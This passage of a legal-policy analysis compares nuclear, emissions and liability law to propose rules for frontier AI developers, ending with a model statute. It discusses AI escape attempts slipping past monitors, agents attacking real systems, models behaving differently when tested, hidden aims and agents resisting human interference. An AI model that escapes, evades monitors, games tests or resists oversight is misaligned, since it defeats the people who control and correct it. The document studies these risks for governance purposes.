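Marburger gives a better reason for considering the losses from stopping, which is that doing without a technology can be dangerous too. He was thinking of energy supply, where safety rules that ignored economic reality could endanger the lives they were meant to protect. The laboratory developer could similarly argue that its model would speed up the search for new medicines.

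This argument is stronger for an industry that society cannot do without than for one company's latest product. If the developer waits, researchers can still use older models and their own skills, so the only loss is the extra benefit the new model would have brought during the delay. Suppose the new model would bring forward treatments that save 500 lives a year, but a safer model could bring forward treatments that save 400. Waiting a year would then mean 100 fewer lives saved. That is a serious loss and could justify accepting a small risk, but it could hardly justify a risk that might kill millions.

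Stopping can also be partial. The developer could run fewer projects, keep the model away from dangerous materials, disconnect it from outside networks, or delay its release for six months while researchers investigate. When a developer claims that no available measure is enough, it may mean that no measure is enough unless it changes its product or timetable. An inspector should ask about each of these restrictions before accepting the claim.

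### Who decides

German nuclear law divides the decision between the legislature and the licensing authority. According to a legal opinion published by the Bavarian Environment Ministry, the legislature may decide for or against nuclear power, but must protect life and health if it allows it. The licensing authority then decides whether a particular plant is safe enough. Under the Wyhl ruling, the authority must consult scientists but may not leave the assessment to them. It may not simply follow the majority view, but must consider every scientifically defensible opinion and adopt the safer assumption where doubt remains.

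Courts can review the authority's work, but they allow it a margin of judgement. The German Constitutional Court declined to replace the decision to develop fast breeder reactors with its own judgement, because nobody could yet know whether the decision would prove useful or harmful and there were no legal criteria for answering that question. It left political responsibility with parliament and the government.

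An authority that followed these rules could not approve the laboratory model just because most experts expected an escaped copy to do little harm. If some experts had sound reasons to expect a catastrophe, the authority would have to assume they might be right. Under the British duty, by contrast, the developer makes the first judgement, and a jury might review it only after people have died.

Even in Germany, the boundary between required precautions and tolerable risk remained in dispute. By the 1980s, operators were adding equipment to limit the consequences of a core meltdown, such as filtered vents to release pressure from the reactor building. In 2001 the environment ministries of Lower Saxony, Saxony and Baden-Württemberg maintained that such emergency measures went beyond the precautions the law required, and the latter two described them as voluntary. The federal environment ministry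 considered them legally required precautions, and Roller agreed in his opinion for GRS.

The label also affected what neighbours could demand. In 1986 a court in Lüneburg held that people living near the Brokdorf plant could insist on precautions that practically ruled out a meltdown, but not on a device to limit the consequences of one. An AI developer could make the same distinction by calling its plans for recapturing an escaped model voluntary. But such plans matter most when nobody can rule out an escape, so the case for requiring them is stronger when the law permits the remaining risk.

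### Training, internal use and release

The laboratory model tries to escape at the same rate whoever uses it, so the number of attempts grows with use. About 3 attempts a month would get past the monitor with 10,000 internal projects, and about 300 would if customers ran 1 million. There would be none in a properly sealed test environment, although recent incidents have shown that developers can be wrong about whether an environment is sealed.

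The legal answer can therefore differ between stages. The table shows how each approach would apply to the laboratory model if the developer had already taken every reasonably practicable precaution. It extends the nuclear and machinery rules to AI by analogy.

| Approach | Sealed training and testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the remaining risk (*Marshall*) | Allowed | Allowed, unless an inspector stops it | Allowed, unless an inspector stops it |
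| Refuse until the precaution exists (*Kalkar*) | Allowed only if an escape is practically impossible | Refused | Refused |
| Come as close as possible (machinery law) | Probably not covered | Allowed with further controls | Allowed with further controls and warnings |

Machinery law can cover internal use because a company that builds a machine for itself also counts as a manufacturer. It is less suited to training, because its requirements apply to a machine that somebody is about to sell or use.

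Internal use still calls for caution, because a model that customers cannot reach may be able to reach the public, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer may also use a dangerous model to write the code for its monitors or to help train its successor. Releasing a model for download carries a different danger, because the developer can no longer switch off every copy. A developer that was unsure about the remaining risk would then have much less opportunity to correct a mistake.

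There is a reasonable case for allowing training under stricter conditions than a company would accept for a finished product, because researchers may need to build a model to find out what is wrong with it. The German Constitutional Court accepted a similar argument about the prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Building it did not commit Germany to using fast breeders on an industrial scale, and was meant to help parliament decide whether to do so. But the prototype had to meet the full safety standard, because an experimental reactor's failure would endanger its neighbours no less than a commercial one's.

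An authority could divide an AI licence into stages, as the German authorities did for nuclear plants. The developer would need permission to train the model, then to connect it to other systems, and then to release it, and would submit new evidence each time. Refusal would become more expensive at each stage, because more money would already have been spent. Kalkar's builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government refused permission to run it. The owners abandoned the project in 1991, after spending about 7 billion Deutschmarks.

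## Duties that require methods not yet invented

When no existing method is good enough, a legislature can set a standard that nobody can yet meet, fix a deadline and leave companies to work out how to comply. Lawyers call this technology forcing. Under a best available techniques regime, by contrast, officials derive the limits from what existing plants achieve. EU law gives factories extra time to test emerging techniques but doesn't oblige anyone to invent them.

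A technology-forcing standard is usually a duty of result, so a company can spend a fortune on research and still break the law.

### Car emissions

In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models by 1976. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by a trade association, notes that Congress based the limits on the air quality it considered healthy, knowing that the technology to meet them did not yet exist. A manufacturer that missed the limits faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

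The Act allowed a one-year delay if the technology was not ready. Manufacturers asked for it in 1972, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused. They challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won in February 1973. As LexPlug's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* summarises the ruling, an agency that refuses a delay because of a technical forecast must show that its forecasting method is reliable, particularly if the forecast departs from expert findings. EPA's forecast was more optimistic than that of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question.

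The court also thought that wrongly refusing the delay would be a worse mistake for EPA than wrongly granting it. A wrong refusal might force manufacturers to stop production, with serious damage to jobs and the economy, while a wrong grant would leave new cars dirtier than necessary for another year.

EPA then granted the extra year but set interim limits that most manufacturers still could not meet by adjusting their engines. Nearly all of them fitted catalytic converters in 1975. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) dates the three-way converter, which also removes nitrogen oxides, to 1981. By then Congress had postponed the full targets more than once. Cars met the hydrocarbon target in 1980, five years late, but did not meet the original nitrogen oxide target until the 1990s.

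The delays did not ruin the policy. A study for CARB, California's air regulator, found that the equipment was expensive but affected car sales only slightly. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, although much of the improvement came from later standards.

### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 American officials learned that several workers at B.F. Goodrich, a chemical company, had died of a rare liver cancer. The American exposure limit was then 500 parts per million, and preliminary experiments in Italy had found the same cancer in rats at 250, according to an official history of the rule in the document archive ToxicDocs. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, reduced the limit to 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours.

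The industry said this was impossible. In one court brief, also in ToxicDocs, it argued that levels below 10 parts per million were not technically feasible. In another, it said there was not a "scintilla of evidence" that plants could reach the limit, and that workers would have to wear respirators all the time.

A federal appeals court in New York upheld the limit in January 1975. ELR's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* says that the judges emphasised the danger to the industry's 6,500 workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether companies could comply. They held that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology. Most plants then met the limit within a couple of years, largely by sealing their equipment and recovering gas that used to escape. They spent much less than the industry had forecast.

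A company that faces an expensive limit has good reason to call it impossible to meet and little reason to check. Courts should therefore be sceptical of such claims, including those from AI developers. But the judges in the vinyl chloride case could risk being sceptical because respirators would still have given the workers some protection if the limit had proved impossible to meet.

### Power plants and "adequately demonstrated"

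The Clean Air Act applies a milder form of forcing to power plants. Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme, explains that section 111 requires EPA to identify the "best system of emission reduction" that is "adequately demonstrated", considering cost, energy needs and side effects on health and the environment. EPA then bases the limit on how far that system can reduce emissions.

Under a 1973 ruling quoted in Syfert's *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, a demonstrated system is one that is reasonably reliable and efficient and not exorbitantly expensive. The industry need not already use the system routinely, but it must be more than a theory or experiment. The EPA can therefore push companies towards a method that few of them use, but it cannot order them to invent one. Equitable Growth (2016), an American think tank, credits similar rules from 1977 with encouraging the development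 of scrubbers that remove about 90% of the sulphur from a power plant's exhaust.

In April 2024 EPA applied the test to carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust for underground storage. According to a letter from the utility group AMP (2025), the main requirements were that existing coal plants capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032 or replace 40% of their fuel with natural gas by 2030, and that new gas plants running most of the time install carbon capture by 2032.

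EPA repealed these requirements in September 2026. In June 2025, it had proposed abolishing every greenhouse gas limit for power plants, with the narrower repeal as an alternative (EPA, 2025). It adopted the alternative on the grounds that the technology was not available "at the scale and pace required" (EPA, 2026). Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), had argued that 90% capture was already adequately demonstrated and that EPA was changing the test. NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* adds that EPA could have required 80% or 75% if 90% was too ambitious.

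The two sides disagree partly about what a demonstration has to prove. A method may work at a few plants, but suppliers may be unable to install it nationwide in eight years. An alignment law with the same wording would raise a similar question whenever one laboratory got a method to work on one model.

Cost estimates were no more stable. NRDC says the 2024 standards were predicted to bring $390 billion in benefits, more than 20 times their cost to industry, which implies a cost below $20 billion. Two years later, EPA estimated that repeal would save up to $310 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, but a company deciding whether to invest in carbon capture could not have relied on either.

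GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review by Congress's audit office, lists 16 November 2026 as the repeal's effective date. EPA has also proposed abolishing the remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing that Congress never authorised them. Environmental and health groups sued within days of the repeal (Gopal, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*, 2026). A coalition of states and cities followed on 1 October. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the merits by 3 November (Jones, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*, 2026).

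Two presidential elections were scheduled between the 2024 rule and its 2032 deadline. Companies that waited for the result of the first did better than any that started building immediately.

### Scanning encrypted messages

British law can require companies to try to develop a method that does not yet exist. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 nevertheless lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom can also require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or source such technology. Ofcom's *Draft Technology Notice guidance* states that this second power covers child abuse material but not terrorism content. A company that disobeys risks a fine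 of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Many security researchers think nobody can scan encrypted messages without weakening the privacy that encryption provides. Software could check a picture on the sender's phone before it is encrypted, but governments or criminals might misuse the same software to look for other things. Signal said it would leave Britain rather than comply.

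In September 2023 a government minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order a company to use scanning technology only where this was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. If no such technology existed, he said, Ofcom could still tell companies to try to develop it. Some newspapers called this a retreat, while the government said its policy had not changed. The statement did not amend section 121, which does not mention technical feasibility, so a later government could take a different view. Even then, Ofcom could make an order only if it considered the order necessary and proportionate.

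Implementation of the power has been slow since then. Ofcom released its guidance on using the power on 8 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but does not appear to have issued any orders yet. Ofcom's *Consultation* explains that the government sets the accuracy standards after taking Ofcom's advice, and that Ofcom or a body it appoints then accredits technologies against them. Even an order to develop technology depends on these standards, because the resulting technology has to meet them.

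"Best endeavours" turns technology forcing into a duty of means, which is fair if the task proves impossible. But a company that would rather not succeed can make a half-hearted effort, and Ofcom would have to judge whether its research was serious. This problem would be smaller for alignment because AI developers generally want their models to obey them, whereas Signal doesn't want to scan its users' messages.

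### Whether alignment meets the conditions for success

Past cases suggest that forcing tends to work under four conditions. The entries below are rough judgements, and those in the last two columns for encrypted messages depend heavily on whose account one believes.

| Duty | Measurable target | Credible penalty | Known direction of research | Bearable harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Yes | Partly, since the full fine was too large to impose | Yes | Yes |
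| Vinyl chloride | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with respirators |
| Carbon capture | Yes | No, since EPA repealed the rule first | Yes | Disputed |
| Encrypted messages | Partly, as error rates | Untested | Disputed | Disputed |
| Alignment | Only for particular failures | Doubtful | For monitoring, but not for hidden aims | Not for the worst failures |

An inspector could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile. Alignment as a whole has no such unit, but a law could set a measurable target for one part of the problem. For example, it could require developers to have, by 2030, monitors that catch 99% of an AI agent's attempts to escape in tests that an authority designs and keeps secret. AISI's recent results suggest that this would be well beyond current practice in some environments, and officials could at least tell whether a developer had passed.

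**A credible penalty.** The penalty of $10,000 per car was so severe that EPA could hardly have imposed it on the whole industry. An AI authority would face the same difficulty if it had to withdraw a model that hospitals and government departments already used. A fine may also be too small to deter. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion. The developer might willingly pay that to release a model a year earlier if it expected the earlier release to earn it €5 billion.

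Under a compromise that Congress adopted for heavy lorries in 1977, a manufacturer that missed a limit could keep selling its engines if it paid a fee large enough to cancel its cost advantage over competitors that had complied. A similar fee would be fair to a careful AI developer, but it would not protect the people endangered by a careless rival's model. A better penalty would be to restrict an agent to a sealed environment until its monitor passed. This would also protect the public, and an authority can more easily withhold permission than take away a product that people depend on.

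By 1970 carmakers had a good idea of what to develop, because the engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s. Lead in petrol ruined his converter, so the government helped by requiring petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. PVC manufacturers likewise knew that they had to stop leaks.

Monitoring AI agents is a similar problem, because researchers can add layers of checks, test them against simulated attacks and see which ones help. But nobody has a working prototype of a method for making sure that a model has no hidden aims, and researchers would struggle to recognise success if they achieved it. A deadline can speed up engineering, but it is much less likely to produce a scientific discovery on time.

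In 1990, California required 2% of large manufacturers' new cars to produce no exhaust emissions by 1998. Electric car batteries were not good enough, and the state dropped the early targets in 1996.

The judges in *International Harvester* could favour delay because another year of dirtier new cars would do limited damage. For a dangerous AI model, wrongly granting an extension may be worse than wrongly refusing one. A refusal would deprive the developer of revenue and its customers of a useful product, but an extension could let a catastrophe happen before anyone finds the missing method. A forcing rule for the worst AI risks therefore needs limits on what developers may do before the deadline, even if that means stopping some uses altogether.

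### What a forcing rule could gain

Existing duties give AI developers rather weak reasons to invent safeguards. Under a "state of the art" duty, a laboratory that discovers an expensive method may simply raise what the law expects of it. By contrast, the first laboratory to meet the target set by a technology-forcing rule could release its model while its competitors were still trying.

The history of car emissions suggests that companies try to develop new methods when the law requires them. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports that patenting in emission control rose sharply each time the standards became stricter. Patents measure effort better than results, but catalytic converters did reduce emissions.

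The EU's Code of Practice already encourages AI developers to advance the state of the art in safety. According to one of its recitals, this includes developing methods that reduce a danger without removing useful abilities, such as preventing help with biological weapons while preserving help with medicine. It also includes finding more efficient ways to reach the same level of safety, which others might then adopt. But the recital sets no target or deadline, so a developer that invents nothing faces little consequence.

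### How a forcing rule could fail

A developer under pressure to pass a test may build a product that passes without meeting the standard the test is meant to check. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars that it sold from 2009. Their software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, especially if the company kept training the model until it passed.

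Missed deadlines also lead to waivers. If every developer fails in 2030, the authority will probably postpone the target, and developers that expect this have less reason to spend money on meeting it. The company that invested most may then lose out to rivals that bet on a postponement. The pressure to postpone would be greater if ministers feared that foreign laboratories were about to overtake domestic ones.

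A drafter can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens if a deadline is missed. In the monitoring example, the law could keep unmonitored agents in sealed environments until the target was met, without allowing the restriction to be lifted merely because every developer had failed. Developers would still ask parliament to change the law, as car manufacturers asked Congress, but the restriction would protect the public in the meantime.

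## Choosing between a duty of means, strict liability and a prohibition

A legislature that gives AI developers until 2030 to invent better safeguards still has to decide what they may do before then, and who pays if something goes wrong. It could impose a duty of means. It could impose strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their models cause however careful they were. Or it could forbid the most dangerous models until someone shows they are safe. In 2026, members of the US Congress drafted proposals of all three kinds.

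### Taking care

One argument for a duty of means is that developers already owe one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, even without a contract. If a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, the developer may be liable if it took no reasonable precautions, even though nobody intended the hacking. Courts can apply this rule to a new technology case by case, whereas an agency has to keep rewriting its standards. An industry would also find it harder to win over the courts of 50 states than a single regulator.

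The Trump administration also favours existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But there are few precedents on how careful an AI developer has to be.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on AI harms in July 2026. It found "no conceptual reason" why English negligence law could not deal with them, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the panel's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless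 acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

The panel also thought English courts could cope with missing evidence. If a defendant kept no records, a judge may draw inferences against it. In *Fairchild* (2002), no one could prove scientifically whose breach had caused an illness, and the House of Lords held that it was enough for a breach to have materially increased the risk. The ambulance patient's family could show only that the missing training prevents 40% of such errors, so this exception might help them.

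The statement offers less to people harmed by a general-purpose model. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the panel thought the developer of such a model was unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The victim would more likely have a claim against the company that built an application on the model. That company can test the application but usually can't retrain the model, so it may be unable to fix a fault it is liable for.

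*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a duty of care that developers would document throughout a model's development. It argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force in America, because courts ask what was reasonable as well as what was customary. For example, the US standards agency NIST suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The paper concludes that a developer without such a plan would breach its duty and be liable for the resulting damage.

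That conclusion goes a little too far, since NIST tells companies to apply its framework as suits their needs, and a victim would still have to prove that a plan would have prevented the harm. The proposal is more useful as a basis for legislation, because a statute requiring the plan and the records would avoid any argument about whether a voluntary suggestion was binding.

Van der Merwe and colleagues support negligence law but doubt that it is enough, and would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. Lawsuits can take years, most end in a settlement that sets no precedent, and the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures spell out what care requires, such as testing a model for autonomous misbehaviour and discussing the results before release.

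### Paying without fault

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks negligence law is weakest when AI systems are hardest to align. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's longer paper, deciding against building the system does not count as such a precaution.

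Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares an AI developer to a driver who runs somebody over. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. It would likewise ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody understood. If the developer had used every state-of-the-art alignment technique and they were not good enough, the victim would lose the case.

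Strict liability avoids this problem. Somebody who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, even if they took every precaution. Weil would treat the training and release of advanced AI the same way. American courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so the change would probably require legislation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that a negligence rule only pushes developers to use established methods. Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for every accident, so it gains from any method that prevents accidents, including one no court or regulator has heard of. This argument is strong as long as the established methods are inadequate.

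Several American proposals move in this direction. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, partly because victims cannot see the evidence of negligence. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

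Van der Merwe and colleagues see a place for strict liability where negligence is hard to prove. But they worry that it could discourage useful innovation, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model did while receiving only part of the benefit. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that this is better than letting developers impose risks on other people.

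The bigger objection to strict liability is that a developer can't pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $200 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by $5 billion but the developer's by only $100 million. Strict liability would therefore not give the developer enough financial reason to buy the safeguard, and nobody could enforce it after a catastrophe that killed everyone. A duty to do what is reasonably practicable would require the safeguard, if an inspector could enforce the duty in time and a court accepted the estimates.

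Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages plus compensation for the harm they suffered.

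This calculation works only if every use of such a system leads to a successful lawsuit. If one use in ten did, each set of awards would have to total $20 billion to have the same effect. If one in a thousand did, the total would be $2 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that loss if there are 10. A model that hid its aims until it could act on them might cause no near misses before a catastrophe.

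Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example the punitive award is 200 times larger. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts cannot do reliably. Weil points out that a regulator faces the same difficulty and has to make its estimate before a failure has revealed something about the system.

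Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. This partly addresses another problem that van der Merwe and colleagues identify, which is that the company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its dangers. An insurer is likely to be more cautious. But *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks. If they refuse to cover advanced models, compulsory insurance becomes a ban for every developer without enough money of its own, and insurers rather than officials decide when to lift it.

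### Forbidding a model until it is safe

Supporters of a prohibition argue from harms that nobody could compensate. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a public statement on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. The signatories want a ban on its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

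Michael Cohen and colleagues gave a more technical argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They considered agents that plan over long periods much better than people can. If such an agent pursues a reward that people can withhold, it has a reason to stop them from interfering. A sufficiently capable agent would also notice most tests and behave well in them, and a test realistic enough to fool it might give it a real opportunity to escape. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

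This argument casts doubt on the evidence that every other option relies on. An inspector who enforces a duty of means and an insurer who sets a premium both need to know how the model behaves. In 2026, agents under test attacked real systems, which suggests that the worry about realistic tests was justified. Weil comes close to agreeing when he writes that no rules short of a global ban on models above a certain capability could ensure safety.

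In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once a new federal department had enough staff and clear rules in place. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

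The bill's definition of superintelligence is too loose for a criminal law. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet this definition. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a developer facing prison would want that limit written into the definition.

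One objection to a prohibition is that scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe, particularly if the law stops them from building the systems they would need to study. For a similar reason, the German judges in *Kalkar* refused to demand absolute certainty. The 2025 statement calls for consensus rather than certainty, but does not specify what evidence should persuade the scientists. Even if they did agree, the permanent ban in the Sanders bill would remain in force unless Congress changed the law.

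The other objection is that developers will move abroad or foreign rivals will overtake them. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This is persuasive if the winner can control what it builds, but if nobody can align the system, the winner is only the first to have an accident. A country that stops alone is still exposed to other countries' accidents, so the bill would have the new department and the State Department seek an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such a ban.

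### Protection outside the laboratory

All three options put the burden on whoever builds the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those improvements.

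Unlike any of the legal duties, resilience protects people regardless of who built the model. A hospital with paper records can keep operating after an attack by an AI agent, whether the agent is domestic, foreign or was downloaded years ago. An ambulance service that rings back every caller will find a call that its own agent hid. These measures also don't depend on whether anyone can align a model.

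Resilience measures work best for harms that people can notice and recover from. A society can restore its computers from backups, but it may be unable to recover if an AI system takes control of the means of recovery. Organisations such as hospitals also have to pay for resilience, while the developer earns the profit. A levy on developers could cover some of the cost, so the two approaches need not compete.

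The British government has focused on the problem of rivals. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

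"Humans must always keep control" describes a result that nobody can yet guarantee. A government that signs the compact will have to decide whether a developer breaks the law as soon as it loses control of a model, or only if it took too few precautions. If Britain waited for other countries before deciding, British developers would have no specific duty during the negotiations.

### Why people choose differently

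Much of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about three facts. The table shows how much each option depends on them.

| Option | If nobody can compensate the harm | If nobody can measure the risk | If rivals abroad follow weaker rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of means | Still useful, if an authority acts before the harm | Can require cheap measures, but gives no clear answer on expensive ones | Makes local developers safer, but not foreign ones |
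| Strict liability | Fails, except where near misses come first | Still compensates victims, but courts and insurers have to guess at the larger risk | Reaches a foreign developer only if it has assets where the victims live |
| Prohibition | Works, if authorities can detect violations | Works, but nobody knows when to lift it | Suffers most, because the banned work may simply move |
| Resilience | Helps only if society can recover | Works against familiar dangers, less well against new ones | Works equally well |

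People who agree about every legal argument could still choose different laws because they expect different kinds of AI accidents. Someone who expects accidents to resemble air crashes, with hundreds of victims and an insurer to pay them, has good reason to prefer strict liability, but someone who expects a single irreversible failure will find it almost useless.

Evidence could settle some of these questions. If AI agents cause many moderate accidents and few large ones, Weil's near misses will be common enough for punitive damages to work. If researchers develop tests that a model can't recognise, an authority could enforce a duty of means with more confidence and would need a ban less. International inspections would weaken the argument about rivals.

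### Combining the options

A legislature can combine these approaches. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that combines a duty of care with a federal power to stop a release. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, that could remove stricter state liability rules of the kind the Future of Life Institute wants. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes an earlier discussion draft that would let people sue developers for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty.

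The most promising combination is a tolerability limit, a duty of means for risks below it, and strict liability for the harm that still occurs. The limit addresses catastrophes whose damages nobody could pay. The duty requires safeguards that a developer might not buy if bankruptcy capped its losses, such as the $1 billion safeguard above. Strict liability compensates the victims of failures that no known precaution would have prevented, and gives developers an incentive to invent new precautions.

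Developers would object that they could follow every rule and still have to pay. Kierans and colleagues see a possible compromise in America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. They think a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt demanding safety standards voluntarily. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe. A cap also worsens the insolvency problem, since the developer loses the financial incentive to prevent damage above the cap, even if it could pay for it.

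A better concession would be to protect a compliant developer from punitive damages but not from having to pay compensation. The tolerability limit would already control the catastrophic risk that punitive damages are meant to discourage. Complete immunity would be a mistake. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers guaranteed immunity would have less reason to do more than the rules require, and safety practices might stop improving while researchers still know little about what works.

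### A model clause

A statute could express the combination as follows:

1. A developer may train, use or release a covered model only under conditions in which the authority is satisfied that the risk of a catastrophe is below the published limit.
2. Below that limit, the developer must reduce the risk of harm to other people so far as is reasonably practicable, for as long as it controls the model.
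3. The developer must prove that a further measure was not reasonably practicable. The court must consider what the public would lose from a delay, but must ignore the developer's lost profit and any other developer's failure to take the measure.
4. When the developer adopts or rejects a measure, it must record the decision and its reasons.
5. The developer must pay for death, injury and damage to property that the model causes by acting against the intentions of its developer and its user. It is no defence that the developer complied with this section, or that nobody could have discovered the fault.
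6. The developer must hold insurance or other funds for these payments, up to an amount that the authority sets according to the model's capabilities.

The statute would have to define "covered model", preferably by measurable capabilities, and "catastrophe", preferably by a number of deaths. Each of the other main phrases reflects a choice on a disputed point, and a drafter could reasonably choose differently.

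| Phrase | Choice behind it | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "train, use or release" | Covers models that escape before anyone sells them | Cover only models on the market, which leaves research freer |
| "the authority is satisfied" | An outsider judges the risk, and doubt counts against the developer | Let the developer judge, as in the EU's Code of Practice |
| "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Cost counts, with a tilt towards safety | "Technically feasible", which probably excludes cost |
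| "for as long as it controls the model" | The developer must follow new research after release | Judge the developer on the day of release |
| "ignore the developer's lost profit" | A profitable model is no harder to delay than an unprofitable one | Count the profit, as HSE does when a plant has to shut |
| "any other developer's failure" | The standard does not fall when rivals relax theirs | Treat common practice as enough |
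| "against the intentions of its developer and its user" | Strict liability covers misalignment, while negligence law still covers deliberate misuse | Cover misuse too, which gives more protection but makes developers pay for criminals' choices |
| "nobody could have discovered the fault" | Removes the development-risks defence | Keep the defence to encourage new products |
| "or other funds" | Insurers cannot veto a model by refusing cover | Require insurance, so that an outsider always checks the risk |

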